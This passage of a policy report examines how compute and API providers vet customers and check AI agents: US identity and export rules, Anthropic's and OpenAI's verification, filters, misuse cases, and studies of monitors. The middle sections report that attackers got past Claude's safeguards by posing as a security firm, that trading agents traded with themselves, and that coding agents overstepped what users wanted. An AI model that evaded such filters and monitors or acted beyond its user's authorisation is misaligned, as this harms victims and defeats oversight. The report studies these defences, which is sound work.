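The US government wanted customer checks for a different reason. Foreign hackers rent American servers so that their attacks appear to come from inside the country, where the National Security Agency may not monitor networks, as The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry* explains. If a provider shuts down one server, the hackers can quickly rent another. A January 2021 executive order therefore told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks, and the 2023 order on AI added reporting on large training runs.

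The Commerce Department combined the two in January 2024, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal applied to US companies that rent out servers, which the government calls infrastructure-as-a-service providers. They would have had to:

- verify the identity of every foreign customer;
- make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same;
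- report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

The Commerce Secretary could also have ordered providers to restrict accounts from a particular country or accounts held by a foreign person with a pattern of misuse. A provider with a good programme against abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks.

Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the identity check had no minimum amount of compute. It would have covered a foreign fraudster who rented one small server for an agent, so it was better suited to agents than any rule based on large training runs. But it did not cover American customers, so providers would have had to question every customer to find out who was foreign, and a fraudster would have had an obvious reason to claim to be American.

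The department had asked for comments on identity checks in 2021 and received 21 responses. Most commenters who discussed costs expected them to be substantial. Some thought the checks would fail because malicious customers are skilled enough to avoid them. Others warned that the powers to restrict accounts would drive foreign customers to providers outside the United States. Heim and colleagues limited their own proposal to frontier models partly because checks on all foreign customers had drawn criticism over privacy, competitiveness and effectiveness.

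The 2024 proposal never became law. Its consultation closed on 29 April 2024. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, removing the basis for the training reports but leaving the 2021 order in place. In spring 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* showed the consultation as still being processed by the government, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* listed the proposal as not enacted.

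The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and some trained models. In certain cases, cloud companies were to ask whether a customer meant to export a model it had trained, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). In May 2025, the government announced that it would not enforce the rule.

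### The rule of November 2026

The first US rule to make data centres investigate who uses their computing power took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an export control, and its purpose is to keep Chinese companies and others from renting chips that they are not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that a company in China could therefore legally use chips in another country that it would have needed a licence to import. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the government says that it wants to close this route. ("Super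 intelligence" is now its official term for AI.)

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence when someone supplies advanced chips knowing that an overseas data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. Group D:5 is a list of more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Iran and North Korea. A company headquartered elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of these places. The rule applies whether the data centre provides access directly or through an intermediary.

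The duty continues after the chips arrive, so a data centre's owner or operator may need a licence if the data centre later begins serving such a company. US export regulations define knowledge broadly enough to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when someone deliberately avoids the facts. This standard is more demanding for a supplier than the one in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, where the platforms' general awareness of terrorist users was not enough to make them liable.

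Computing power counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. That is about one-eightieth of the 60,000 in Heim and colleagues' training run, but far more than an agent needs. A single server with eight H100s could run a capable open-weight model for many agents, yet it reaches only about 1% of the threshold.

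The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt from this requirement if the supplier files certain reports. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

### How a data centre would comply

Suppose a data centre in Norway has 4,000 H100 chips, and a company registered in Singapore wants to rent 1,000 of them for six months. The data centre might proceed as follows:

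1. It asks who owns the customer and follows the chain of ownership to the top. The Singapore company belongs to a holding company in Luxembourg, which belongs to a company with headquarters in Shenzhen, China. The customer therefore falls under the rule.
2. It asks whether the customer will use the chips itself or supply computing power to others. If the customer is a reseller, the data centre also has to find out about the reseller's clients.
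3. It calculates the computing power. A thousand H100s have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, which exceeds 12 million.
4. It asks whether the chips will run a commercial recommender system, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. The rule exempts these systems. This customer wants to train a language model, so the exemption does not apply.
5. It applies for a licence, which the bureau decides case by case, or offers the customer fewer chips. Renting out 700 would bring the total to about 11 million, below the threshold.
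6. It keeps checking for changes, such as a Chinese company buying another of its customers.

In the third step, the data centre must include chips at other sites if the sites are linked to share work as one system. A cautious operator would also add up usage by all its customers from the listed countries. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up computing power as key issues on which companies should consider commenting, which they can do until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already served customers from the listed countries above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence.

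Apart from the recommender exemption, these steps concern who the customer is and how much it rents. An American fraudster could therefore pass every check and run thousands of agents on the remaining chips, while a Chinese hospital that rented 1,000 chips to analyse X-rays would need a licence. A broker under a similar rule would check who owns its client, then send every order to the exchange without looking at the price or size.

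The rule shows that a government is willing to make compute providers investigate their customers and to hold providers responsible for what they should have found. A legislator who wanted providers to check agents' operators could use the same methods for establishing ownership, but would need a different basis for choosing whom to check.

### Doubts about enforcement

The government issued the November rule without the usual advance notice and comment, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. It is too early to judge the rule by its results, but banks' experience and the objections to earlier proposals suggest where it may fail.

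Ownership checks depend on records that can be wrong or missing. Egan and Heim point out that shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, made it hard for FinCEN to enforce its rules on banks. In response, FinCEN began requiring companies in January 2024 to report who controls them, but it exempted American companies in March 2025. The Norwegian data centre would need reliable records from Singapore, Luxembourg and China, and might have to accept documents that the customer supplied.

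According to the 2024 proposal, foreign resellers might not track who their customers are, which made it harder for investigators to identify hackers. The November rule covers indirect access, but a data centre that rents chips to a reseller normally sees only the reseller's account. Wedbush was in the same position with its clients' thousands of traders.

A customer might also split its work among several providers to stay below a threshold. Bank customers did this when cash transactions above $10,000 became reportable. Egan and Heim suggest that compute providers share information to detect such splitting, though US antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other. Splitting a training run usually slows it down, because the machines have to exchange data constantly. Agents are much easier to spread across providers, since each can run on its own server, so a threshold aimed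 at agents would be easier to evade.

The bureau's ability to monitor data centres abroad is also in doubt. US officials can punish a foreign data centre by stopping its future chip purchases, but they cannot switch off the chips it already has. The bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter export rules. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the government has not published its evidence against each of the five countries or shown how much of the problem it could have solved by enforcing the existing rules better. The rule appeared while US officials were scrutinising Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had reportedly arranged $12 billion of chip deals with Nvidia. According to Johnson, some of those chips may have gone to China.

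Egan and Heim recommend building up staff and expertise in the Commerce Department before relying on such checks. For comparison, they cite a 2024 federal budget of $229 million for FinCEN, including money for 350 employees. They also note that few banks complied with reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, when nobody enforced them, and that reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Foreign data centres could likewise ignore a rule that nobody enforces against them.

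### Whether an agent could open its own account

An agent might also try to rent a server without its operator's involvement. Egan and Heim raise the concern that an AI system could acquire computing power to copy itself, and say providers should make sure every customer is a real legal entity. They report no test of whether this could happen.

Commenters told the Commerce Department in 2021 that providers had no standard set of sign-up questions but normally required an email address and a payment method. The repair firm's purchasing agent has both, so a provider that asks for nothing more has not established that its customer is a person. An agent would find it harder to supply company registration documents or government identification by itself, though Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of the information providers collect.

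An agent often would not need to open an account. If the repair firm gives its agent the login to its verified account, the agent can rent more servers under the firm's name. An investigator could still use the identity check from sign-up to find out which firm was responsible, but the provider would have no reason to repeat the check when the agent ordered another server.

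## How API providers police their customers today

API providers already verify some customers, filter requests and close accounts, although the law requires little of this. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published descriptions of their measures, which begin when a customer accepts the terms of use.

### Terms of use and identity checks

A provider's terms of use restrict what customers may do and where they may be located. Anthropic, for example, prohibits use of its services from China because of "legal, regulatory, and security risks", as The Hacker News (2026) reported. The terms let a provider close an account without proving that the customer broke the law. But a fraudster can accept the terms and then ignore them, so the provider also needs a way to find out who its customers are.

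In 2025, OpenAI began requiring the organisations behind API accounts to be verified before using its latest models (Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*). According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, customers may now have to pass a business check, an identity check or both before using certain products, features or models. OpenAI may compare a company's details with official registration or tax records and screen it for risk.

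Anthropic started asking some consumer accounts for government ID and live selfies in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check for organisations too. Anthropic may ask customers for verification when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine checks. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* pointed out that Anthropic did not specify which uses would trigger a request.

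| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may have to verify | Organisations and individuals who want certain products, features or models | Selected individuals and organisations |
| What an individual shows | Physical government ID, and sometimes a selfie | Physical government ID, and sometimes a live selfie |
| What a business provides | Legal name, address, official documents, and its activities or intended use; sometimes a tax or registration number | Legal name, address and registration number, plus a representative's ID |
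| What happens if the check fails | The customer keeps its existing access | The customer can retry, then ask for help |
| People who use a customer's agent | No check described | No check described |

OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation. A fraudster who wants ten verified accounts therefore needs ten people's documents, which are harder to get than ten email addresses. But someone who fails the check can keep using the models already available to that account. An agent that orders brake pads on stolen cards probably doesn't need OpenAI's newest model, so its operator might never have to show ID.

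The checks also require customers to hand over sensitive data. When Anthropic introduced its check, some users worried that the company would store their data and use it for other purposes, TechRadar reported. Anthropic's verification partner, Persona Identities, collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic can view them in some cases, such as when reviewing an appeal, but says it does not copy them to its own systems or train models on them. This limits how many companies hold the images, but customers must still trust Persona with a record of their face, which, unlike a password, they cannot change after a leak.

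### The people behind a verified account

Neither company describes checking the identity of the people who use a customer's agent. Suppose a software company sells a purchasing agent to 2,000 repair shops and serves them all through one API account. The provider may have verified the company and one of its employees, but it may not know any of the shops' names. If one shop is a fraud, the provider can block that shop's requests once it recognises them, but closing the account would also cut off the other 1,999.

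The software company knows its customers better than the API provider does, much as Wedbush's clients knew their own traders better than Wedbush did. The provider could ask the company to investigate, but Wedbush also asked its clients to investigate and sometimes accepted a denial without supporting evidence.

Operators may also buy access to a provider's model through a cloud company. Anthropic sells Fable 5, one of its most capable models, through its own platform and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A customer who buys through a cloud company already has an account with it, so how well the customer's identity is checked may depend on that company's procedures.

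### Extra access for security researchers

Some customers have a good reason to ask for work that looks dangerous. A security researcher may need a model to examine malicious software or check whether a flaw is real. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes passkeys, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted researchers and organisations more capable models for authorised defensive work. Individuals must pass a government ID check and a know-your-customer check to join.

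Since 1 September 2026, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, typically a physical key that plugs into a laptop or taps against a phone. Members without one go back to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. If identity is checked only once, a criminal could steal a verified researcher's password and use the account. With a hardware passkey, the criminal would also need the physical key.

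Anthropic offers different customers different versions of the same underlying model. In June 2026, it released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. The public version, Fable 5, has much stronger filters.

Tiered access reduces the harm from false positives. A bank that considers a charity risky may close its account, whereas an API provider can give an unverified researcher a more restricted model and let them apply for fuller access. This lowers b, the loss to each wrongly refused customer, in the earlier test of whether a check is worthwhile.

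But verifying a researcher's identity does not show that each task is authorized. A member with a valid passport and a security key could still ask a model to probe a website without the owner's consent. The provider would know whom to report afterwards, which should deter many people, but it usually could not tell from the request whether the owner had consented.

### Filters on individual requests

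After a customer gets access, automated filters check its requests. Anthropic's filters, called classifiers, are smaller AI systems that run during a conversation and stop the main model from responding if they detect a potentially harmful request or reply. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately made them block some requests that were probably harmless. The table shows how this works for computer security, with illustrative examples in the first two rows.

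| Request | Example | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly safe | Change the colour of a button on a website | Allowed |
| Probably harmless, with a small chance of harm | Explain why a login program crashes on unusual passwords | Blocked if it falls within the "safety margin" |
| Could be defensive or harmful | Search a program for security vulnerabilities | Blocked |
| Clearly harmful | Build a chain of attacks that exploit several flaws | Blocked |

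The safety margin protects against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. A weak jailbreak may only get the user an answer in the second row, which was unlikely to cause harm anyway. A universal jailbreak would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic reported on 30 June that nobody had found one for Fable 5, but expects somebody eventually will.

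The margin also blocks legitimate work. Anthropic made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and many users complained that the safeguards were too broad. When the filter blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8, an older, less capable model. This is less disruptive than giving no answer, but an agent in the middle of a difficult task may do worse with the older model.

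In June Anthropic trained a new filter against one jailbreak and reported that it blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also flagged harmless coding requests more often, but Anthropic did not give a false-positive rate in the same announcement. Without that rate, nobody outside the company can judge whether the added protection justified the disruption to customers.

Even if a filter blocks 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. In this case, Anthropic expected anything that got through to be too vague to help an attacker. A provider can also notice when one account has made dozens of blocked requests, a pattern that a filter looking at each request separately would miss.

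### Account review and stored data

A provider has to keep requests to look for patterns across them. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can investigate jailbreaks and stop attacks. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers". A law firm, for instance, may have promised its clients that nobody else would keep their documents. Stored text could also leak, which puts every customer at risk even though very few misuse the model.

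A 30-day retention period may also be too short for some investigations. Suppose a fraudster starts ordering parts on 1 March. If a supplier complains on 20 March, the provider can still read all the requests. But if the supplier learns of the fraud only when card companies reverse the payments on 30 April, the provider can read nothing from before 31 March. A longer period would help this supplier but also expose every honest customer's text for longer.

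A review can end in a ban, and Anthropic gives repeated violations of its usage policy as one possible reason. Banned customers can appeal through a form that its safeguards team reviews. OpenAI is less flexible when an organisation fails verification, because its staff can't manually override the result and don't give further details about a specific decision. The company publishes a list of common causes, such as a blurry document or details that don't match. That would help an honest firm that had mistyped its address, but a firm that failed a risk screening would have little idea what to correct.

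### An espionage campaign that Claude mostly carried out

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an attack on about 30 organisations worldwide, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Paul, Weiss's summary of Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude as an agent, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive testing.

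Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company's Threat Intelligence team, which investigates real cases of misuse, discovered the campaign. Anthropic then banned the accounts involved, notified affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies and other companies. It also added new classifiers and began developing tools to detect such attacks earlier, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*.

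This case is the clearest evidence that an API provider can act as a chaperone. Anthropic could cut off the agent's access to the model and warn targets that might not have known about the attack. A compute provider would have had much more trouble recognising the campaign.

But Anthropic acted only after its model had done much of the attackers' work. The false story succeeded because Claude could not check whether the targets had hired the user to test their systems. Verifying the user's identity would have made the story harder to sustain, though even a genuine security firm can attack a company without permission.

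Banning the accounts also did not stop the group from opening new ones or using another company's model. Anthropic's report warned that attackers could exploit similar models in the same way. By sharing its findings, Anthropic may have reduced this switching between providers, since others could look for the same pattern, but they would have had to recognise the group under different names.

### Sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 accounts

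On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). AI companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic said these campaigns broke its terms and its ban on use from China.

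The campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account. The repair firm's agent, at the 1,000 requests a day assumed earlier, would exceed that on its first day. Some of the fraudulent accounts may have been much busier than others, but a limit on each account's activity could easily have missed most of them. Anthropic had to connect accounts that may have looked ordinary on their own, just as a drug regulator must combine several distributors' sales to see that a pharmacy is buying too much.

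The case also shows that a rule against customers in a particular country achieves little if the provider cannot reliably tell where they are. Anthropic introduced ID checks two months later, but only for selected users. If it had required a check for every account, the companies would have needed documents for 24,000 apparent customers, which would have made the campaigns more expensive.

Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to investigate, because the companies were using its model to build competing products. Success against distillation is therefore weak evidence that a provider would work as hard to protect third parties, such as a parts supplier that loses $100,000 to an API customer's agent.

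### Why Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to immediately suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it turned off both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

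The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The technique made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested older models and reported that several less capable ones, including one from OpenAI, could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, removing Fable 5 did little to stop anyone from finding them, because an attacker could use another model.

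The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). On 26 June, it had already approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Restoring some access by approving named organisations was more practical than sorting millions of individual users.

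Anthropic was already checking some customers' IDs in June, but those checks were not designed to establish nationality. It accepts driving licences, for example, which generally don't show citizenship. An IP address would not have helped much either, because it suggests only where a person is, so it would have misclassified Americans travelling abroad and foreign students in the US. Anthropic could have asked users to declare their nationality, but they could have lied.

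The order was even harder to apply to agents. Suppose the repair firm's owner is American, the mechanic who asked for brake pads is Canadian, and the agent sends its requests overnight. The API provider sees only the firm's account. The repair firm knows who its employees are, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised both customers and developers to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

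A gatekeeper that lacks a fact it needs can collect it, guess or refuse everyone. The US order left Anthropic no time to collect users' nationalities, and guessing would have let some foreign nationals through. Anthropic blocked everyone, including all Americans, so its false positive rate was 100%. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* calls this the only practical way to comply, because the order applied to people using a shared cloud service rather than to a separate export.

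A broker can block an order with an absurd price because the price is in the order, but an API request does not show the user's nationality. A duty to refuse customers who intend to commit fraud would raise a similar problem, although a provider can look for evidence of intent in the text. The Norwegian data centre in the earlier example also lacked information it needed, but it could ask for ownership documents before renting out the chips.

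Anthropic objected to the order, arguing that a narrow jailbreak should not force a company to withdraw a model used by hundreds of millions of people. If regulators applied that standard to everyone, it said, companies could hardly release any new models. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

### Holding back new models

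A provider can also prevent misuse by withholding a model from the public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his explanation that the filters fell short of what Anthropic thinks more capable models need. Anthropic had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

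Separately from the release pause, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. The delay is mainly meant to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows its users' intentions and human values. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Only the release pause depends on how well the misuse filters work.

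The pause is like a broker's refusal to offer a new trading service until its pre-trade controls are ready. It treats every customer alike, so the provider does not have to guess who is dangerous. But honest customers have to go without a better model, and the pause does nothing about misuse of models already available. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker filters, wrongdoers can use that one.

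Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards to support these decisions, and that more than 100 others were following. The company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence of why they rose, but investors did not visibly punish the company for the delays.

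Anthropic itself set the standard for its filters and can decide when they meet it. The pause is costly, which makes it more credible than a promise in a policy document. But a company under greater financial pressure could set a lower standard or end a similar pause early.

### Missing figures in misuse reports

Anthropic continues to publish cases of misuse. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, lists Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Countering misuse of AI*, with 37 of the codes the company uses for groups it tracks. These reports describe misuse that the company found, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the share of misuse that its checks miss, so the 37 groups could be nearly all the serious ones or a small fraction of them.

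Comparing providers by the number of cases they report would be misleading. A provider that reports 40 cases may attract more criminals than one that reports four, or it may look harder for them. A provider that investigates thoroughly also finds more incidents that could embarrass it. Like Facebook's reports to the FTC, a provider's description of its filters could be detailed without revealing how much the filters miss.

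Government bodies and private organisations took part in thousands of hours of attempts to break Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested the old and new filters and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. These tests support the company's claims about its filters, but they do not show how many fraudsters pass its identity checks or how quickly it finds them afterwards.

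Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including the research organisation METR, what CyberScoop describes as "employee-like access" to its models. This lets the evaluators test the models more deeply than an ordinary customer could. To measure how much misuse Anthropic fails to detect, they would also need records of what customers had done.

An auditor could estimate the miss rate by examining a random sample of accounts that the provider had not flagged, but the sample would have to be large. If one in 10,000 of these accounts is being used to seriously misuse the model, a sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about 90% of the time. A sample of 100,000 would contain about ten, and to find them the auditor would have to look through the private work of about 99,990 harmless customers.

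Complaints are a less intrusive way to estimate how much misuse a provider catches. If victims report 50 abusive accounts and the provider had already flagged 30 of them, its checks caught 60% of the misuse that victims noticed and could trace to that provider. The estimate would be less reliable for espionage, because a company that does not know about a break-in cannot report it.

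## Experiments on checking agents' actions automatically

In a controlled test, researchers know which actions are harmful, so they can count the harmful actions a check misses and the harmless ones it blocks. The tests closest to the market access rule treat AI agents as a broker's clients and check their orders before those orders reach a simulated market.

### Trading agents behind a broker's checks

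*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, by having them trade a simulated stock in 1,680 sessions of 12 minutes. Every minute, the model received the orders in the market, its own trades and the reason any of its orders had been rejected, and then chose its next orders. Its task was either to buy 40 lots (units of stock) as cheaply as possible or to act as a market maker, which offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the difference between the two prices.

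The basic checks rejected orders that were too large, that spread the agent's offers over too many prices, or that would have traded with the agent's own orders. A stricter version also capped the total size of the agent's open orders. Without that cap, the checks would reject an order for 60 lots but accept six orders for ten lots each at the same price.

Neither model triggered a misconduct alert while buying. As market makers, both sometimes traded with themselves, which regulators may treat as a wash trade. Without the checks, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions, and in 2 of 30 when its instructions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Haiku did it in 3 of 240. With the checks, neither model traded with itself.

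The number of these alerts was bound to be zero, because the checks rejected exactly the orders that would have caused them. Sonnet still attempted 16 such orders. A regulator who counted only alerts could not tell a well-behaved agent from one that the checks kept stopping, so a broker should also keep records of rejected orders.

The checks also reduced Sonnet's market making by about 15%, measured by the lots it both bought and sold. Of its 89 rejected orders, 63 broke the limit on the number of prices, which had nothing to do with trading with itself. Most of the reduction therefore came from a rule that prevented none of the misconduct seen in these sessions. A broker could loosen that limit for this client, but might need to keep it for a client that tried to manipulate prices.

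Nandi and colleagues also trained a detector to identify manipulation after it happened. It caught order patterns that simpler rules missed, but it had been trained on patterns of the same kind. It wrongly flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, legitimate market maker that often replaced its orders, but none of 400 sessions by other legitimate traders. An average false positive rate would not show that the errors were concentrated on one kind of customer.

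### Crashes made of ordinary orders

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) studied what happens when many agents react to the same news. They gave three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, a position of 300 shares and a fake headline about an accounting investigation. The OpenAI model sold in 77% of cases and the other two in every case, nearly always the whole position.

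The researchers then simulated a market for a $100 stock, with up to 800 agents that followed these measured decisions. Each agent decided once every four minutes. A price fall of at least 5% counted as a flash crash. After the fake headline, 100 agents based on the DeepSeek model caused a crash in 2% of runs, 200 caused one in 92%, and 300 or more caused one in every run.

Each agent was selling only about $30,000 of stock near the market price. The broker in the earlier example would have let all of these orders through, since it allowed orders of up to 20,000 shares. The crash happened because hundreds of sales arrived within four minutes, faster than other traders could buy.

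Two controls outside the model largely prevented this. A fast halt froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp price drop, without waiting for a model to respond. Hard limits capped each agent's position at 300 shares and stopped the agent from trading after a 3% loss. The table shows the average deepest price drop with 400 DeepSeek agents, after the headline and in a separate crash that other traders started.

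| Condition | Fake headline | Crash started by others |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Agents with hard limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with the fast halt | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents with both | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The hard limits were less effective against the headline because the agents sold before they had lost anything. The limits stopped an agent from trading without selling its shares, which also mattered. When Wang and Saxena replaced them with an automatic sale after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each wave of sales triggered the next. A kill switch designed to undo an agent's position can therefore do more harm than one that only stops the agent.

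The fast halt sometimes interrupted normal trading. In an hour without a shock, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Google agents 2.4 times. At ten minutes per halt, the Google agents could have lost up to 24 minutes of the hour. A less sensitive trigger reduced the Google agents' average to 1.5 halts and still kept every shock close to its level without agents.

The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks did not start in any of 300 headline runs. The rule that triggers it compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, which was also falling.

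### Proving that an order follows the rules

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a stronger guarantee. An AI system would translate a firm's written policies into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. An order would then go through only if Lean confirmed a proof that it followed those policies, for example that it used no more than 10% of the day's available capital.

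Rashie reports no experiment with agents or orders. The claimed speed of five microseconds per check comes from Amazon's use of Lean to test software that controls access to computer systems. An acknowledged weakness of the proposal is that if the AI system mistranslates a rule, Lean will correctly prove that a forbidden order complies with the mistranslated rule.

A proof would also not show that the rule was sensible. Morgan Stanley's software enforced Rochdale's limit correctly until employees raised it, and a proof would have confirmed that the Apple orders were within the new limit. For a simple limit, brokers' software already gives a definite yes or no. Formal proof might add more where dozens of rules interact, but someone would need to test that.

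### Checks on open-ended actions

Most agents do things that no one can check by comparing two numbers. Deleting a folder, for example, may be what the user wanted or a disaster, so a check has to interpret the action. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has such a check, called auto mode, which replaces the prompts that ask users to approve each command.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead the classifier to make a bad decision. A quick first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders only what the first flagged.

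On 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's employees, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, the second stage raised the share of missed cases from 6.6% to 17%. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate after both stages could easily be from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. The check is meant to stop dangerous actions that the user hasn't authorised. It would probably stop the repair firm's agent from trying a password it found in an email, because the mechanic never asked for that. It would be less effective against a fraudster who tells an agent to order parts on stolen cards, because the agent would be doing what its user asked.

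Other classifiers look for harmful users. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reads activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages in long agent sessions, compared with 72.7% for a general-purpose model that read the text. It wrongly flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions in the test, many of which resembled misuse, but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary programming sessions. Its false alarms would therefore fall mostly on customers who do legitimate security work.

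Only whoever runs the model can read its activations. An API provider could therefore use a classifier that relies on them, but a compute provider would need access to the customer's machine to use one on the customer's open-weight model.

The cost of running automatic checks has fallen enough that it is no longer the main obstacle. Alfano and colleagues' classifier reduced the model's output by 0.6% when it ran on an additional chip, and by 4.8% when it shared the model's chips. Anthropic's early filters added 23.7% to the cost of running its models, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for AI, and a later version added about 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a first stage that uses little compute, also reads activations, and decides what a more compute-intensive stage should examine. However, OpenAI reports that monitoring every request in which its Astra model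 uses tools still takes significant compute.

A check also has to flag misuse at the right time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on about 6,200 simulated agent conversations. In one, the agent sends a phishing email at message 25 and forwards the stolen data at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt work that was still harmless, and a flag at message 71 would be too late to protect the data.

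When allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, most monitors caught 78 to 96% of the harmful tasks that a user had divided into innocent-looking steps. But even the best one raised its first flag at the right time in only half of them, and most of the badly timed flags came too early. The monitors also often flagged conversations in which the agent had already refused to help.

### Why most alarms are false

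A 10% false positive rate may be acceptable in a laboratory, where perhaps half the cases are harmful. Serious misuse of a commercial service is much rarer. Suppose an API provider handles 10 million agent sessions a day, 100 of which are harmful, and its check catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

- **True alarms:** 0.9 × 100 = 90
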